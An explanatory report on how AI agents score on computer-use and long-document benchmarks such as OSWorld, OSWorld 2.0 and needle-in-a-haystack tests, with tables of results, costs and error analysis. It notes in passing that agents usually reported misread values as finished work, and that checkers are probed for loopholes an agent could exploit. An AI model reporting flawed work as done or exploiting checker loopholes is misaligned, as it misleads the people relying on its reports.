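# How well AI agents perform routine online work and long-document reasoning tasks

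## What do these tests ask an AI agent to do?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, using tools such as a mouse pointer, a keyboard or a program that runs code. On its own, a language model only takes in text and writes what comes next, but tools let it open a mailbox, fill in a form or edit a spreadsheet for someone. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, to measure how well agents do this. Many benchmark tasks come from ordinary office work. Others test how well a model handles a long text, since much office work starts with one.

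Routine online work means filling in forms, updating spreadsheets, answering email, making bookings and keeping records. The procedure is usually familiar, and a second person could check the result. Long-document reasoning means answering a question from a text of many thousands of words by finding the relevant passages and then comparing, counting or judging them. *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a legal case, in which a model has to extract facts and legal provisions from the files and combine them, and a small detail can change the judgment.

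Suppose a company exports its accounts mailbox as a single file of 3,000 messages and asks an agent to find every unpaid invoice above $2,000 and enter each one in the finance department's web form. This job requires both long-document reasoning and routine online work. The form-filling is repetitive. If there are 20 such invoices, the agent must enter a supplier, invoice number, amount and due date and click Submit 20 times. Finding the invoices is harder than it sounds, because no message contains the word "unpaid". An invoice might arrive in March and its payment confirmation 400 messages later under a different subject line, while a credit note in between may have reduced the balance to $1,900. Companies already build agents for similar work. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes one for insurance claims that reads an intake document, completes the submission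 in an insurer's web portal and saves the confirmation as a file.

### Tokens, the context window and chain of thought

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The ratio varies by model, and Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words for some of the company's models and about 555,000 for newer ones, which divide text differently.

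The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used in training. If the 3,000 messages average 200 words each, the mailbox contains 600,000 words. By the three-quarters rule, that is 800,000 tokens, which fits in a window of a million. At 555,000 words per million tokens, the mailbox is about 1.08 million tokens and too large for that window. The instructions, the model's replies and the result of every tool call also take up room. Even when a text fits, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, according to Anthropic.

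Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer". The method was to put a few worked examples in the prompt, which sufficiently large models then imitated. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). This may help because writing out steps lets a model use more computation on problems that need more steps. Today's reasoning models write out steps without examples, often in text the user never sees. In the invoice job, a model might write that invoice 4471 was for $2,300, that a credit note took off $400, and that the remaining $1,900 is below the limit before it removes the invoice from its list.

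### The loop of observing and acting

An agent has to act as well as reason to fill in a form. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a pattern in which a model alternates between thoughts and actions. A thought doesn't change the outside world or bring back new information. An action, such as opening a page, produces an observation that the model can use in its next thought.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* sets out how this works on a desktop:

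1. An application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool request, for instance a left click at a given point on the screen.
3. The application performs the click on a virtual computer and returns the result, usually with a fresh screenshot.
4. The model either requests another action or ends with a message to the user.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model stops calling tools or the application reaches its limit. The model has no direct access to the computer. It can include several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. This saves time, but if the click fails, the typing may go into the wrong field, so Anthropic tells developers to stop the batch at the first error. An agent that doesn't check the screen could press Submit on the finance form, miss a red notice about the date format, and go on to the next invoice.

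### Working by screen and working by code

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that compares two ways an agent can do the same task, such as renaming three tracks in the audio editor Audacity. An agent using the graphical user interface (GUI) receives a picture of the desktop and may only click, drag, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts. An agent using the command-line interface (CLI) calls the program's named operations and never has to locate a button. Both kinds of agent had the same goals, starting states and checks, but they failed differently. GUI agents got lost in menus or made mistakes in long sequences of operations, while CLI agents mostly failed when their set of commands lacked something the task required.

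*OpenComputer* (2026) points out that working by code is often faster because it skips the slow cycle of screenshot and click. In the mailbox, a short script could go through 3,000 messages and list every amount above $2,000 in seconds, while an agent reading the screen would have to scroll. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a comparison on phone tasks, found that commands had some of their largest advantages on tasks that involved filtering many items by several conditions. Its tasks came from a set designed to bring out the strengths of commands, so the finding is weak evidence of how often such tasks come up. A script can easily match "$2,300", but the agent would have to read a supplier's remark that "we're all square on the March order" to understand it.

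An agent may have to use the web form, because plenty of business software offers no commands. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) repeats an estimate that 60–80% of enterprise workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces. The estimate dates from 2018 and is only a rough indication. A middle option for web pages is to give the agent the page's structure as text, so that it can act on a named field or button instead of a position on the screen.

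*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) treats the screen and commands as two interfaces to the same work, and predicts that sufficiently capable agents will do equally well through both, though perhaps not equally efficiently. That seems plausible when both interfaces offer the same operations. Often they don't, and a task may then be possible through only one of them.

### The parts of a benchmark

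A benchmark has five parts that matter for interpreting its scores: the task, the environment, the harness, the step limit and the checker. A small exercise in OpenAI's developer guide to computer use shows all five. The task is to create a visitor badge for Mira. The environment is a single web page with a name field and a button, cut off from the internet. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and shows it results. Here, it lets the model read the page, type and click. The step limit is six. When the run ends, the checker, a few lines of code, reads the page and reports an error unless it shows "Badge ready: Mira".

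Full-size benchmarks have the same structure. Each of the 369 desktop tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* has its own starting state and checking script. In one task from its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a written guideline, use an old reimbursement portal, match receipts in the mail to charges at the bank, and react to an email that arrives halfway through. The designers host their own copies of the email and banking sites so every agent starts from the same state. A second language model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of information.

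Most checkers of this kind look at the result and ignore the agent's account of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking, where the checker looks for the reservation in the database even if the agent says it has booked the flight. A checker can be a program, a language model or a person. Programs are cheap and consistent, but they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Models are better at checking open-ended work, such as whether an email is appropriate, but their judgments vary from run to run and need to be compared with human ones. People are slow and expensive. *OSWorld 2.0* relies mainly on programs, with a model judging 11.53% of the total score. To find out why an attempt failed, researchers read the trajectory, the full record of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions.

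A score depends on both the model and the harness. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) gives models three ways to operate the same desktop: a separate tool for each operation, a single tool with the operation as a setting, and code that can contain loops. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds shell commands to the usual clicking and typing on *OSWorld 2.0*, so comparing its scores with those of screen-only agents does not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tools.

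Step limits need the same care. Each of the finance form's four fields takes a click and a typing action, and submitting the form takes one more click. That is nine actions per invoice, or 180 for all 20. An agent that performs one action per step would reach a 150-step limit during the seventeenth form, even if it had read the mailbox correctly. An agent that can send all of a form's actions at once needs about 20 steps.

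### Partial scores and finished tasks

Benchmarks with long tasks usually divide each task into requirements, or checkpoints, and report two numbers. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas. If task *i* receives a score *s* between 0 and 1, and there are *n* tasks, then

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Binary completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / n

If an agent meets 19 of 20 equally weighted requirements on each of 100 tasks, it scores 0.95 on every task, and its partial score is 95%. Its binary completion is 0% because it did not fully complete any task. An agent that completes 95 of the tasks and meets no requirements on the other five also has a partial score of 95%, but its binary completion is 95%.

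Real agents fall somewhere between these two. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement, it would finish a 20-requirement task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 27 requirements, close to the average in *OSWorld 2.0*, the probability would be about 25%. Mistakes in practice are not independent, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why the gap between the two numbers widens as the number of requirements grows.

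*OSWorld 2.0* introduced partial scores because pass-or-fail marking gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that failed only the last check. Whether partial credit reflects useful work depends on how easily a person can find what is wrong. A person can spot an empty box on a form at a glance. But if the agent enters 19 invoices out of 20, nobody can tell from the finance system that one is missing, and someone has to go through the mailbox again to find it.

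Neither number measures how consistent an agent is. The same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. For a monthly job, the second figure is probably more relevant.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The best-known test of long texts is much simpler than the invoice job. The developer Greg Kamradt published it in 2023, when context windows were growing quickly and it was unclear how much of them models could use. According to LOOM-Scope's *NIAH*, the tester places a random fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), asks the model for it, and repeats this with the fact at different depths and with texts of different lengths. In the version described in *Nevermind* (2024), the haystack is a set of essays by the investor Paul Graham.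 The needle is a recommendation to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day" when visiting San Francisco, and the tester asks the model what the best thing to do in the city is.

A model that fails this test cannot reliably use text that it nominally accepts, but passing shows only that it can find one fact under helpful conditions. The question repeats the needle's wording, and the answer comes directly after those words. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) names this pattern as one reason why near-perfect results may overstate what a model can do with a long text. The rest of the haystack is also irrelevant, so a model can safely ignore it. Li and colleagues contrast such texts with dense ones in which every sentence matters. Their dense task is a chain of 2 to 512 statements about family and similar relationships, and misreading a single link gives the wrong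 ancestor. Scoring can also be lenient. In their own retrieval tasks, an answer earns full marks if it contains any one of the expected keywords.

Later versions of the test address some of these gaps. *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning* (2024) hides two or three numbers in the text and asks which is largest, so the model must find and compare them all. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) includes questions that require two steps of inference and makes the model cite the needle as evidence for its answer.

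A needle test on the mailbox would have the agent find the amount on one named supplier's invoice. It would not measure two abilities that the actual job requires. The first is multi-matching retrieval, returning every item that matches a query, because the agent must find all 20 invoices without being given a supplier's name. The second is logic-based retrieval, finding items by a condition instead of by matching words, because the agent must judge each candidate's balance and payment.

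## Can agents do short tasks on ordinary websites and office programs?

The strongest agents now complete nearly all the short computer tasks that researchers set them. These are tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet to another format. In 2024, the best model completed about 12% of one set of these tasks on a desktop computer. By August 2026, the best single model completed 86% of a corrected version of that set, and in December the leading models scored 98% on another set of tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint.

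### Where the measurements began

*WebArena* (2023) gave agents working copies of websites because live sites may block automated visitors and change without warning, which makes comparisons unfair. The researchers built the copies from open-source software that many real sites use, and imported data from real sites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists an online shop, a social forum, a code-hosting site, a program for managing a website's content, and a map, with 812 tasks in total. Many of the tasks are variations on each other, since XLANG Lab counts 241 templates.

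In one task, the agent has to plan a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums by finding them on Wikipedia, locating them on the map, and working out an efficient route, then write the route into the introductory file of the right code project. People complete about 78% of the tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a figure of 35–45% for agents, but that range probably describes older models, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the leading models scored close to the maximum on public browser benchmarks by December 2026.

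OSWorld, which XLANG Lab released in April 2024, extended this kind of test from the browser to a whole Linux desktop. Its 369 tasks involve spreadsheets, slides, image editing, email, web browsing and programming tools. About a third need more than one application, according to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed every task. An agent may reach the required final state in any way. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature the user wants, and the agent passes these by reporting that they can't be done.

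People completed 72.36% of the original tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%. XLANG Lab traced most of the models' failures to too little knowledge of how the programs worked and poor GUI grounding, which is the ability to find the exact point on the screen for a given button or cell. For example, a model could correctly interpret a request for a green background but click beside the right layer.

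### The rise on OSWorld-Verified

XLANG Lab published a repaired version of the tasks in July 2025, in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), and keeps an official leaderboard. To be listed, developers must let the lab run their agent or, if the lab trusts their institution, submit the full records of their own runs. The figures below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official leaderboard dated August 7, 2026. The middle column covers single models that see screenshots and have no separate tool for running code.

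| By the end of | Best single model, by screen | Best agent of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 43.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 56.0% (Agent S2.5 with o3) |
| October 2025 | 62.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 69.9% (Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts) |
| December 2025 | 62.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.6% (Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts) |
| April 2026 | 80.4% (Holo3) | 80.4% (Holo3) |
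| August 7, 2026 | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) | 90.2% (Intelligence Indeed's agent, with code) |

Some of these gains come from the test conditions, such as how many steps or attempts the agent gets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, though Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50. Agent S3, a harness from the company Simular, scored 62.6% with GPT-5 when it tried each task once, and 69.9% when it made ten attempts and chose among them. A user would have to pay for all ten attempts to get that improvement.

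Gaps of a point or two mean little, because most entries come from a single run. When developers ran an agent more than once, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2.2 points. Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% on the official board and 85.0% in the lab-reported figures that R&D World (2026) collected in June, a difference well below 2.2 points.

Agents first passed the human score of 72.36% in December 2025, with the ten-attempt version of Agent S3. Single models working by screen passed it in April 2026, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and H Company's Holo3 scored 80.4%. These scores don't show whether agents beat an experienced office worker on the same tasks. The human score came from college students, and Epoch AI suspects that they spent many of their slower attempts learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. The students also did the original 2024 tasks,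 while the agents did a repaired version for which XLANG Lab had rewritten most of the instructions.

### What a score of 86% covers

The tasks are realistic but small. Epoch AI reports that people take a median of two minutes per task, and that the shortest solution takes a median of six actions (clicks, text entries or keyboard commands). About 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One long task, marking a set of multiple-choice English exams and recording the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions.

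The score is also an imperfect measure of how well an agent uses a screen. Epoch AI found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and could use scripts to avoid much of the clicking in another 30%. Agents without a code tool can do this too, by opening a terminal and typing. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two software packages for handling tables instead of filling in the spreadsheet by hand. That would be sensible in an office, but it means a rising score may partly reflect better programming.

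Some of the remaining failures come from ambiguous wording. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was too ambiguous to be fair. They also judged about 10% of the tasks seriously flawed. Scores close to 90% are therefore hard to interpret, and a model that gains two points may only have become better at guessing what the task's writer meant.

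This probably explains why developers have moved on to harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published for the model's launch in September, reports results on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, but gives no OSWorld-Verified score. The August board predates Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra.

The newest models are better than their predecessors at longer professional work. On AutomationBench, a test of business automation, Claude Fable 5 scored 17.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's comparison. By November, the best scores were 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2 (Newsroom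 America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3%, so the new model's score was about 64.5%.

These models are unlikely to score below 86% on OSWorld-Verified. But Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any single model on that benchmark and completed fewer than a fifth of the AutomationBench tasks, so a high score on two-minute tasks is a poor predictor of success on longer ones.

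### Office programs through a browser

The strongest evidence on office software comes from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The firm set out to build a benchmark, but the best models scored too close to the maximum to be ranked, so it published its findings instead.

The 52 main tasks use the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. For each one, the agent gets a short brief and one or more files in a real OneDrive folder. In a simple illustration, a spreadsheet lists spending on paper, ink and tape for May and June, and the agent has to enter the missing June total in cell C5. It clicks on the cell, types 200, presses Enter and finishes. A fixed program with no language model in it then opens the saved file and confirms that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. The program gives partial credit item by item.

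The agent has 17 tools. Fifteen operate the browser, for instance by taking a screenshot, clicking at a point, pressing keys, scrolling or switching tabs. Another runs several browser actions in one call, and the last ends the task. Most tasks allow 120 turns, plus 50 more if the agent has to deliver a second file, and every task has a two-hour limit.

The agent can't open the files directly or get their text in any other form. It has no accessibility tree, the text description of buttons and fields that browsers provide for screen readers. Office for the web draws much of its interface as a picture, so the page's source code doesn't contain the spreadsheet's cells. The agent therefore can't use most of the shortcuts that make OSWorld scores hard to interpret.

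GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%, each at its highest reasoning setting. Two tasks that require the agent to follow a drawn line, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, account for all of the points Opus 5.5 lost, over 90% of those Astra lost, and over 80% of those Terra and Sol each lost. Without these two tasks, the scores rise to 100% for Opus 5.5, 99.9% for Astra, 99.6% for Terra and 99.5% for Sol.

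The line-following tasks were difficult for Opus 5.5, which earned only about half the available points on two of them. Its average of 98% over 52 tasks means it lost about one task's worth of points, all on those two tasks.

The models differed more in speed than in accuracy. Artificial Analysis estimated the time per task by dividing the tokens each model wrote by its usual output speed, which leaves out time spent waiting for pages to load. By this measure, Astra and Sol take 1.5 minutes per task, Terra takes 1.9 minutes, and Opus 5.5 takes 7.8 minutes. The slowest model with a reported time, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, takes an hour.

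### Misread values

The remaining errors are mostly misreadings of the screen. Artificial Analysis examined the points lost by seven models and attributed between 48% and 100% of each model's losses to this cause. Terra, Sol, Opus 5.5, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Difficulty locating items on the screen (GUI grounding), the main weakness of 2024, has largely disappeared for models of this class. OpenAI also reports improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in screenshots of professional software, where GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%.

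Misreadings are probably harder for an agent to catch than bad clicks. If an agent clicks on the wrong menu, it can see the mistake in the next screenshot and go back. But if it reads $2,300 on an invoice as $2,800 and types that into the right box, the form accepts the number and the next screenshot looks normal. The agents in this test usually reported such work as done.

Retrying a task can fix only some of an agent's mistakes. For Terra, Haiku 5.5, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, between 29% and 54% of losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. If an agent always misreads the same figure, comparing its attempts won't reveal the mistake. Retrying would help with the other losses, but only if someone could tell which attempt was right.

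### The cost of working by screen

Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser. The models received the same briefs and files but had only three tools: one to run code, one to view an image and one to end the attempt. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, and each attempt cost much less.

| Model | Cost per attempt in the browser | Cost per attempt with code |
|---|---|---|
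| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

A thousand attempts in the browser cost $170 with Terra and $2,900 with Opus 5.5, compared with $87 and $940 with the other tools. The choice of model affects cost even more than the choice of tools. In the browser, Opus 5.5 costs 17 times as much as Terra, though both score 98%.

With code, the models gained 2 points from 98%, which left almost no errors, so they must have recovered most of the points they had lost on the line-following tasks. This may be because a script can enlarge a drawing or read its coordinates from the file, while a screenshot shows it only at the size of the screen. Code also reads a cell's value as text, so the model can't misread a digit. The models had much more trouble seeing the documents than doing the office work itself.

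The comparison is imperfect because some briefs name an action in the Office interface, such as cutting text with Ctrl+X, and Artificial Analysis left these unchanged for the code runs. The checker examines only the saved file, so a script that moves the text another way presumably gets the same credit.

The saving was larger on a separate set of long banking tasks, where using code cost about 80% less than using the browser for Terra and about 90% less for Luna. The model has to process a new image each time it looks at the screen, and a long task requires many of them. The browser is therefore worth using mainly for programs that can't be accessed any other way.

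### How much of office work is "solved"?

It is close to accurate to call short, well-specified edits to Excel, Word and PowerPoint files "solved". After models scored highly, Artificial Analysis tried making tasks harder until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and building tasks around the steps where agents had gone wrong. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. The firm itself judged which tasks were fair, but a deliberate search that finds so few failures is better evidence than a high score alone.

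The 98% score includes partial credit. Opus 5.5 lost points only on the two line-following tasks, so it fully completed the other 50, or 96% of the total. Terra's 99.6% on those 50 tasks could mean several errors in one file or one error in each of several files, a difference that would matter to someone relying on the files.

The word also applies to only some models and some kinds of work. MiMo-V2.6-Pro takes an hour to do tasks that Astra does in a minute and a half. A fixed checker requires tasks with a definite right answer, such as a total in a cell or a paragraph in a certain place. It can't test whether a presentation would persuade a client or whether a memo leaves out the most important risk. All 52 tasks use three programs from one company, with the right files already in the folder.

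The headline score also leaves out the 25 banking tasks. These have a median of 10 source files and allow 350 to 900 turns each, while the main tasks allow at most 170. Artificial Analysis based the banking tasks on one scenario from a larger test, which *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes as four projects lasting several simulated weeks, with thousands of input files and 91 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which reached 86% on OSWorld-Verified, was the best model when that larger test came out earlier in 2026. It met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

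## Why do agents fail more often when a task takes hours?

On a long task, an agent has to find more information and keep track of it for longer, and a single wrong detail can make the result wrong. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified but only 20.6% of a new set of tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. By autumn, the best published completion rate on the long tasks was 32%, or 42% with modified tasks and grading.

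### A benchmark of longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, and 69.6% of them take a skilled person more than an hour. XLANG Lab wanted the difficulty to come from steps that depend on each other, so it excluded tasks that were long only because they repeated an action or combined unrelated jobs. About two thirds of the benchmark's tasks require at least two programs or websites. The rest require only one. For example, one task is to rebuild a metal bracket in a design program from an engineering drawing.

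A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each program from tutorials and official documentation, and took task ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with people who do the jobs produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely. Most of the tasks therefore reflect an informed outsider's idea of professional work, though many of the input files are real or adapted from real ones.

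The agent works on a full desktop with access to 31 websites that XLANG Lab hosts. Most are copies under new names, such as MailHub for Gmail, so that an agent can't open the real site by mistake. Each task starts with files, old messages and account records already in place.

In 10 tasks, messages that change the requirements arrive while the agent is working. In six, the agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user, and human reviewers found all its answers reasonable in a test of 20 tasks.

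The checker tests the final state of the files and websites against about 27 checkpoints per task on average. Before XLANG Lab accepted a task, two people completed it, and the lab ran several strong agents on it to look for loopholes. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route, a checker that tested only the stops would also accept a driving route.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

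In the expense-claim task, the user has attended the AI conference NeurIPS and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs reimbursed. The agent starts with the reimbursement guideline open and three websites in browser tabs: email, the bank and the expense portal. *OSWorld 2.0* follows one agent through the task:

1. At step 9, the agent reads the account codes in the guideline, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
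2. At step 10, it opens the mailbox, which contains emails about the registration, the flights and two Airbnb stays.
3. At steps 97 and 102, it opens the Airbnb receipts. One lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent has to pick out the total, $2,353.99.
4. At step 139, it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost center, which appear nowhere else.
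5. At step 249, it filters the bank account by travel and compares two flight charges and two Airbnb charges with the receipts.
6. At step 274, it runs a short program that puts screenshots of the evidence into three documents for upload.
7. At step 290, it fills in the first page of the new report.
8. At step 492, after entering five expenses, attaching the documents and choosing an approver, it submits the claim.

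The claim received a partial score of 0.76. The agent had entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments, so the attempt counts as a failure in the binary completion rate. The portal still accepted the claim and gave it a report number. The user would probably learn of the errors only when someone in finance sent the claim back.

Although no single action here is difficult, the agent has trouble because it reads a rule at step 9 and needs it almost 300 steps later, after working through dozens of unrelated screens.

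### The first results

XLANG Lab tested seven models with a limit of 500 steps. The agents saw the desktop only through screenshots. In the lab's main results, shown in the table, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models ran at their highest reasoning settings. The top three models could perform several actions in one step.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
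| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

The two metrics rank the models differently. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks. Opus 4.8 writes six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score is only about five points higher, but it completes 20.6% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. The extra tokens seem to go mostly into finishing tasks that a model writing fewer tokens would leave nearly done.

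The cost per finished task, which is the cost per task divided by the completion rate, is about $350 for Opus 4.8, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7. An employer's actual cost would be higher, because someone still has to work out which fifth or eighth of the tasks the agent got right.

Completion falls as tasks get longer:

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
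|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cut-offs are based on rough time estimates. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as two to five hours, and XLANG Lab averaged the midpoints. The zero in the last row is weak evidence about any one model, since an agent with a 13% chance of success on each task would fail all 17 about 9% of the time. The last two rows together are stronger evidence, because GPT-5.5 finished a fifth of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes but only one of the 38 longer ones. XLANG Lab left Opus 4.8, the best model, out of this comparison.

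Some agents ran out of steps. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Opus 4.7, limited to one action per step, had a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500, so a higher limit might well have helped it more. GPT-5.5 failed for other reasons. Its score rose only from 46.7% with 150 steps to 49.5% with 300, and was the same with 500. XLANG Lab found that the limit seriously affected only one of GPT-5.5's 108 attempts.

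### Scores since June

OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0. These are partial scores, so they should be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not its 20.6%. They also come from a later release of the benchmark (August 2026) and cover only the tasks that work offline.

Steel.dev's list of published results includes binary scores for some newer models. The table also includes two results from Vellum, a software company that repeats Anthropic's launch figures for Claude Fable 5.1.

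| Model or agent | Tested by | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 72.9% | 36.1% |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks | 72.6% | none listed |
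| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, offline tasks | 70.5% | none listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, offline tasks | 69.2% | none listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |

Opus 5's score varies by seven points depending on the test conditions, which is more than most of the gaps between neighboring models in the table. It scored 68.3% when tested by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, and 75.4% with Anthropic's modifications. Anthropic published an earlier figure of 70.6%, and OpenAI lists 70.2% on the offline tasks.

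Anthropic's modifications probably account for part of Fable 5.1's lead. With the modifications, Opus 5 scored 4.8 points higher than in Anthropic's earlier result, and Fable 5 scored 6.8 points higher. Subtracting these gains from Fable 5.1's score leaves about 71% to 73%, close to GPT-6 Astra's score. This correction is rough because other settings may also have differed.

An agent can earn more partial credit than another and still complete fewer tasks. Simular's Sai scores six points higher than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on partial credit but almost four points lower on completed tasks. The completion score is more useful to a company that plans to hand over whole jobs, but OpenAI and Google published only partial-credit scores.

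Binary completion rose from 20.6% to about 32%, a large gain for a few months, though some of it may come from changes to the tasks and grading between the June and August releases. Steel.dev lists no score for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but both beat their predecessors on other tests of professional work and would probably do better here too.

Agents have become faster as well as more accurate. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. Both are faster than the median skilled person, at least when they get the task right.

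### Small errors over hundreds of steps

A simple model shows why length alone could cause this much failure. It applies the earlier calculation for requirements to single steps: if an agent gets each one right with an independent probability *p*, and any error ruins the task, the chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. For an agent that is right 99% of the time,

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04

Tasks on the original OSWorld take about 30 steps on average, while Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0 when it takes one action per step. If any mistake fails the task, an agent that makes one mistake in every hundred steps would finish about three quarters of the short tasks and one in 25 of the long ones. Under this model, scores could also rise quickly, since improving from 99% to 99.8% accuracy per step would let the agent finish 53% of the long tasks.

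The real results contradict this formula in several ways. It treats every step as the same amount of work, but GPT-5.5 takes about 150 actions per task and Opus 4.7 about 318, and their completion rates are similar, at 13.0% and 13.9%. From these numbers, the formula gives a success rate per action of 98.6% for GPT-5.5 and 99.4% for Opus 4.7. That would mean Opus 4.7 fails less than half as often per action, but it may only be dividing the same work into smaller actions.

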